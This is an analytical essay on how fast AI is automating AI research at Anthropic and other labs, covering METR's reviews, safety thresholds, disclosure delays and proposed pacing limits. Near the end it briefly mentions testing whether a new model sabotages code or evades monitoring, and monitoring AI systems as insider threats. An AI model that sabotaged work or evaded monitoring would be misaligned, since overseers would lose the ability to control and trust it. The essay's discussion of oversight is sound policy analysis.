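Anthropic has also relied on a staff survey for a safety decision. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the February 2026 risk report relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to show that the model could not automate AI research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR found that the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%.

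Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It did not question the people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never directly answered the original question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's introduction that their answers would help to rule the risk in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see", which could have encouraged low answers. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had only summaries of the conversations.

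METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. For later surveys, it recommended more respondents, neutral wording and the option to give any percentage. It also criticised the question, because AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing every researcher. In its survey of technical workers, METR also advised companies to ask managers, who may judge the value of other people's work more soberly than those people do.

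### Trials with and without AI

Employees can be wrong even about whether AI helps. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed (interval: 2% to 39%). They thought AI had saved them time, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

That slowdown no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. The margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect. But METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to join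 and others held back tasks. One finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Measuring how long a task takes has also become harder, because developers now start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models seem to speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial is now unreliable. Even a reliable result would apply to open-source developers doing separate coding tasks, not to researchers at a leading AI company.

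A company could measure researcher uplift more closely by randomly assigning some people to use AI for everything and others not to use it at all. METR is considering this design for its own trials, but it expects even more people to refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise for the same number of participants. An employer could require its staff to take part, but it would lose output from those working without AI, and the loss would grow with the uplift. If AI makes a researcher 2.5 times as productive, a month without it loses 60% of the output they would have produced with it.

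### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders struggle to judge the pace of frontier research because most of it happens inside the companies, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. They can, however, look at what customers buy, what chips cost and how often new models appear.

Todd likes revenue best because it is the hardest measure to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting more use out of it. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81x. But one popular product can cause a surge like this without any change in the pace of research. Revenue may even fall as research speeds up, if a company with a limited supply of chips moves some of them from customers to its own research agents.

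The price of compute should rise if the AI workers it runs become more valuable. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100 chip cost about $2 an hour to rent and could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers, or 20 cents an hour for each. If those workers could do the work of office staff paid $50 an hour, companies would bid far more for the chips. Prices had been falling by about 30% a year, but they had just risen 30% in four months, which left them roughly 46% above the old trend. The increase may have been an early sign of automation, or just a shortage of chips while coding agents were becoming popular. A market price doesn't show which company is using the chips or whether it is using them for research.

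Release dates are easy to track, but they don't show on their own how fast models are improving. The gaps between Anthropic's leading models shrank in early 2026, which could mean faster progress or smaller improvements per release. A company improving at the industry's rate of 15.5 ECI points a year would gain about eight points per release if it released a model every six months, and fewer than three if it released one every two months.

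Release dates also don't cover models that a company keeps to itself, and much of the evidence for Anthropic's acceleration came from its unreleased models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests tracking the gap between the best model a company uses internally and the best one it sells. A company that gains a large advantage from using a model in its own research has a reason to keep that model private for longer. Safety concerns can also delay a release, so companies would have to explain the gap as well as report it.

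### Whether more data would settle the argument

*When AI Builds AI* came out of a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was but broadly agreed that it was possible. Toner and colleagues conclude that such an extreme scenario may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the new systems began operating outside the company.

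People who see the same data can still draw opposite conclusions, so secrecy is only part of the difficulty. In 2025, sceptics could point out that models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected rapid progress could reply that the software tools were at fault and that performance would soon improve once they were fixed. When AI automates more research tasks, people who expect rapid progress think each gain will speed up the next, while sceptics expect progress to stall after AI has automated the tasks that are easy to specify and check. More of the same data won't resolve this disagreement until AI reaches the harder tasks.

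The workshop may have been too pessimistic about how much evidence can change forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the report, expected only a small speed-up in 2026 and changed his forecast after METR's findings about Anthropic. But METR examined an acceleration that had begun about a year earlier, and it had far more access than outsiders normally get. Its findings also don't settle whether the acceleration will keep growing, the question that divided the workshop.

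Toner and colleagues describe the public evidence as patchy and almost entirely dependent on what companies choose to release. Collecting data takes effort, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company may select the figures that help it attract investment. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. Public reports can also leave out uncertainty. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below 2x (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would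 have been more informative.

These problems are an argument for mandatory disclosure, but the CSET report lists it only as one option, alongside voluntary reporting and better protection for whistleblowers. People at the workshop disagreed about it. Those with government experience said that companies already shared useful information informally. A legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what the government hears, and it could fix a list of measures that soon goes out of date. But Toner and colleagues note that the transparency rules in California and the European Union do little to reveal how far companies have automated AI research. They suggest that any new system could have two levels, with detailed reports to the government and more general ones to the public.

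Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, which could be averages for the whole industry. Averages would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a speedup at a single company, which is the event forecasters most want to detect. If one of five companies doubled its pace and the other four didn't change, the average would rise by only 20%.

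## Whether a warning would come early enough to act

A government that could see every figure inside an AI company would still need time to respond. Lead time is the interval between a usable signal and the point where action no longer helps, less the time taken to measure, publish, decide and act:

$$\text{lead time} = (t_{\text{too late}} - t_{\text{signal}}) - (d_{\text{measure}} + d_{\text{publish}} + d_{\text{decide}} + d_{\text{act}})$$

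In the earlier example, the government needed 18 months to respond. On the old trend, it had 28 months before the danger arrived, so the lead time was 10 months. At twice the pace, it had 14 months, so the lead time was minus 4 months. The example assumed the government knew on the day a model reached the warning level. If measuring and publishing took another four months, the lead times would be 6 months and minus 8 months.

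It is hard to say when it will be too late to act, partly because that depends on the action. Better security helps only until somebody steals the model, and keeping a new model out of research helps only until it has worked on its successor. Forecasts of when the danger will arrive also differ widely. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. The same article reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. A response that took 18 months would be far too slow for a catastrophe within six months, but might be fast enough for one a few years away.

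### What the companies count as a warning

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with thresholds for research automation. Some thresholds depend on what a model can do, and others on how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic's thresholds are in its July 2026 policy, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares with the company's later statements. The other two companies' thresholds are in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

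| Threshold | Triggered by a skill | Triggered by a speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Two years of progress in one, observed or expected, with AI plausibly a substantial cause |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An AI agent is better than human research scientists | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
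| Google DeepMind | A model could do all the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

AI would likely reach a threshold that requires it to replace researchers too late to warn of a speed-up, since Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while AI was still mostly assisting people. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires much less, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November.

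Speed thresholds can also come late, because a company can observe faster progress only after it has begun. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold requires progress at five times the old pace for several months. Under Greenblatt's formula, reaching that pace would take a researcher uplift of about 34x, compared with 5.3x for a doubling. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure, its models would improve in that time by as much as they used to in 15 months. Google DeepMind's version could apply much sooner, but it doesn't quantify "substantially", so outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had passed it.

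Anthropic's policy addresses some of this delay by letting the company act on a doubling it only expects. Zinner argues that this matters because a benchmark trend reflects only research that has already happened. However, an expectation is much harder to check than a benchmark score.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

At Anthropic's old rate of 13.6 AECI points a year, two years of progress is about 27 points, so meeting the speed threshold would require roughly that gain in one year. But the policy compares the pace with both the fastest progress Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI and the progress it would expect to make without that help. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

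In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her conclusion fits the comparison with the past, since METR's best estimate is that progress has doubled.

The comparison with a company without AI is harder to meet. On METR's estimate of AI's role, Anthropic's pace without AI would now be about 1.2 times its old pace, so doubling it would require 2.4 times the old pace. On a strict reading, a pace of 2x falls short, although 2.4x is well within METR's range of 1.3x to 3x. Further acceleration would close the gap, so it matters that the policy lets Anthropic count the acceleration it expects.

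Small differences in the estimate shouldn't decide the matter. The gap between 2x and the 1.97x that METR derived from Anthropic's August risk report would be about 0.4 AECI points a year, well within the error bars of a single model's score.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The delay in publishing these findings therefore probably did not hide an immediate catastrophe, but it does show how long a borderline result takes to reach the public.

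### Sixteen weeks at double pace

Anthropic published the report on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it covered the company's models only up to 15 July. METR's review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. If progress was twice as fast as before, the delay cost

$$16 \text{ weeks} \times 2 = 32 \text{ weeks}$$

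of progress at the old pace. The table applies the same calculation to the events before and after it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks after 15 July | Equivalent weeks at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic reports a speed-up below 2x | 4 | 8 |
| 29 October | METR finishes its investigation | 15 | 30 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review | 16 | 32 |
| 10 November | Anthropic states that it has met the threshold | 17 | 34 |
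| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | 20 | 40 |

At about 26 AECI points a year, the score rises 8 points in 16 weeks, more than the 5.8-point jump that drew attention to Mythos Preview. The dates in The Indian Express imply that Anthropic finished training both Model 3 and Model 4 after the period covered ended and before METR published, so METR was reviewing a risk report about models that the company had already surpassed.

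METR concluded that the February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. But METR's review is dated 8 May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Most of the delay after 14 August came from the investigation; publication took only a week once METR had finished. Anthropic has since given six METR staff employee-like access, which should shorten future reviews because the staff won't have to start from scratch. Mother Jones points out that this access still depends on the company's policy and gives the staff far less independence than bank examiners have.

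A permanent team would not remove the delay in noticing that the trend had changed. Anthropic's models had been improving faster since October 2025, but the company did not conclude until November 2026 that it had met the threshold, even though it had more data than anyone else throughout those 13 months. Some of that time was unavoidable, since a few new models were not enough to tell a lasting change from a one-off jump. But companies can be slow to notice simpler things too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), by a security blogger, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's safety filters that the company had not noticed earlier.

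More progress would occur during the same delay if the pace kept rising. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress takes one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. A 16-week review would take less than a third of the one-year period. If it began at the start of the three-month period, more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace would occur before it ended.

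### The warning in the stock-market filing

Anthropic disclosed its conclusion in the registration statement for its stock-market listing, and changed the wording twice in about two weeks. In the original filing of 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

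The second amendment, filed on 10 November, stated that Anthropic had met the threshold. Its explanation, which Zinner quotes, rests on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". That statement is compatible with Anthropic's judgment in the previous day's Mythos 5.2 system card that this model had not met the threshold.

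Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The same amendment set the price range for the shares, in an offering that Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says could raise up to $64.4 billion. A company has strong legal reasons to tell investors about a risk like this, and those reasons may have done more than Anthropic's safety policy to make the conclusion public. The conclusion was of limited use as a warning because Anthropic did not identify the future models, estimate how much they would speed up its research or give a date, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

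The filing also left Anthropic's response open, as the company was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering policy changes to keep people in control of frontier development. At the time, Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight.

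Anthropic's existing policy described some of what it planned to do at this threshold. It would record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for insider threats, whether from people or AI systems. It also planned ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models were aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. These measures would be most useful if they were in place before the threshold was reached, because monitoring systems take time to build.

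### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's first major steps to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

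In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. A delay to one training run can have such a small effect because it doesn't stop the research behind it. Researchers can use the six weeks to start the run with improved methods, and rival companies continue as before.

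The 14-day wait probably slows progress even less. If a new model would raise Anthropic's pace from 2 to 2.2 times the old pace, researchers lose only the extra 0.2 during the wait, because they still have the previous model. Over 14 days, that is about three days of progress at the old pace, or little more than one day at the new pace.

Whatever its effect on the pace of progress, a two-week wait gives testers a chance to find out whether a model sabotages code or evades monitoring before it works on its successor. They would have to work much faster than METR, whose investigation took 11 weeks, though checking one model for dangerous behaviour is a narrower job than explaining a whole company's progress. Whether the wait is useful depends on what Anthropic tests and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

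Amodei also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve. The pause protects the public from misuse of those models, but does not by itself slow research inside the company. It could also give outsiders less time to act on a warning, because they would have fewer recent models to test.

A longer delay would hurt Anthropic more if its rivals didn't join. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the October filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic did so a month later, but only for six weeks. The policy's more demanding recommendations are for the industry as a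 whole, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI proposed a shared limit on the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

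Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that models may not go below without extra safeguards.

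Perplexity has some advantages as an early warning. Developers can measure it during pre-training, months before anyone could test the finished model as a research assistant. It captures gains from better methods, which a limit on training compute would miss, as well as gains from more compute. It also changes gradually, whereas a benchmark can go from nearly useless to saturated in a year or so.

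Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

The history of reasoning models supports his first objection. Their gains in mathematics and programming did not come from predicting ordinary text better, so a perplexity limit would probably have missed most of the acceleration of 2024. A company could game the limit simply by making a model worse at predicting the test text while keeping its useful skills. If the limit restrained only pre-training, companies would have a reason to move effort into methods it doesn't cover.

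Kaplan works for a competitor that would be subject to the limit, but these objections don't depend on trusting him. Perplexity could still be one useful signal among several, particularly if outside testers chose the text and kept it secret. A limit based on perplexity alone would be a poor guard against automated research, because AI research depends heavily on the programming and problem-solving skills that reinforcement learning improves.

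### Rules that count compute

Governments have mostly used a simpler measure, training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

Leading models are far above this threshold. If the rough guess of 10^27 calculations for Mythos Preview is right, its training took 100 times the threshold of 10^25. But if efficiency grows 10x a year, a developer could match Mythos Preview with 10^25 calculations after two years. At 3x a year, this would take about four years. It would take nine months if efficiency grew about 500x a year, the rate needed for algorithms alone to double the pace of capability growth.

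Those periods may be too short, because some efficiency gains appear only in large training runs. The European Commission can also change the threshold and designate models below it on other grounds. But each revision takes time, and lowering the threshold brings in more models that pose little risk. Faster algorithmic progress would force the Commission to revise the threshold more often, with less time for each revision.

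A compute threshold is even less useful for detecting a speed-up at a company whose models it already covers. According to METR's account of Anthropic's acceleration, a regulator watching only training compute would have seen nothing unusual. The Act's threshold also doesn't count the compute a company uses to run AI researchers.

Compute remains much easier to observe and restrict than ideas. Few companies can make chips, which are physical objects, and a large data centre takes a long time to build and needs an enormous amount of power. A researcher can take an idea to another company without carrying anything. Anthropic's disclosures show the difference. Observer reports that the November filing listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, while most of METR's best evidence about how research was speeding up remained secret.

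Limiting compute could also slow research that AI had already accelerated. In Greenblatt's formula, overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress goes 2.5 times as fast. Suppose a government then froze training compute and halved the compute available for experiments. Algorithmic progress would fall to about 1.8 times its old pace, and growth in training compute would add nothing, so overall progress would be

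$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.5 \times 0.5^{0.45} \approx 1.2$$

times as fast as before AI began to help. The restriction would remove most of the acceleration without anyone having to identify the ideas behind it. How well it would work depends on how far AI researchers can do without experiments, which nobody has measured well.

### Acting early or waiting for better evidence

The case for acting early is that certainty takes too long. Confirming the change of slope at Anthropic took about a year, during which its models made about two years' worth of progress. The published estimates also moved quickly at the end. Zvi Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5x to about 1.7x and then 1.9x, and the first came only six weeks before METR's report. Anthropic would have trained more models while someone waited for the number to settle. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano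 wants companies to pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

There is also a serious case for waiting. The slope of the capability trend nearly doubled in 2024 without automated research, so a rule based only on the slope would have given a false alarm. And if Naam is right that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in real research, a government acting on them could impose a costly pause on systems that were not close to replacing researchers. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks full automation of AI research is a realistic possibility for 2027, worries that some people now treat it as the baseline. He recommends plans that still work if it takes longer.

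A false alarm can be expensive. Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks. A pause in training wastes only part of this, since the chips can still serve customers and run smaller experiments. Lost sales could matter more, because models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If only the more careful companies paused, less careful ones might take the lead. An unnecessary pause would also make people less likely to believe the next warning.

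How strong a warning needs to be depends on the cost of the response. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a warning is real, and that acting now would prevent 100 units of harm if it is. Waiting 16 weeks would show for certain whether it is real, but acting then would prevent only 50 units. For a measure that costs 10 units, acting now has an expected benefit of

$$0.3 \times 100 - 10 = 20$$

whereas waiting, and paying only if the warning proves real, gives

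$$0.3 \times (50 - 10) = 12$$

The cheap measure is worth taking now. If a measure costs 30 units, it is better to wait, because waiting has an expected net benefit of 6 and acting now has an expected net benefit of 0. Acting now is better only if the measure costs less than about 21 units. That threshold would rise to 30 if waiting meant that no harm could be prevented.

The numbers are invented, but they show why one noisy signal can justify some responses and not others. Recording what AI agents do, testing new models before using them in research and preparing a pause are relatively easy, and a company can reverse them if the alarm proves false. A long halt to frontier training needs stronger evidence, unless the people deciding have good reason to think the next review would come too late. Preparing the halt in advance also shortens the time needed to act, so the warning doesn't have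 to come as early.
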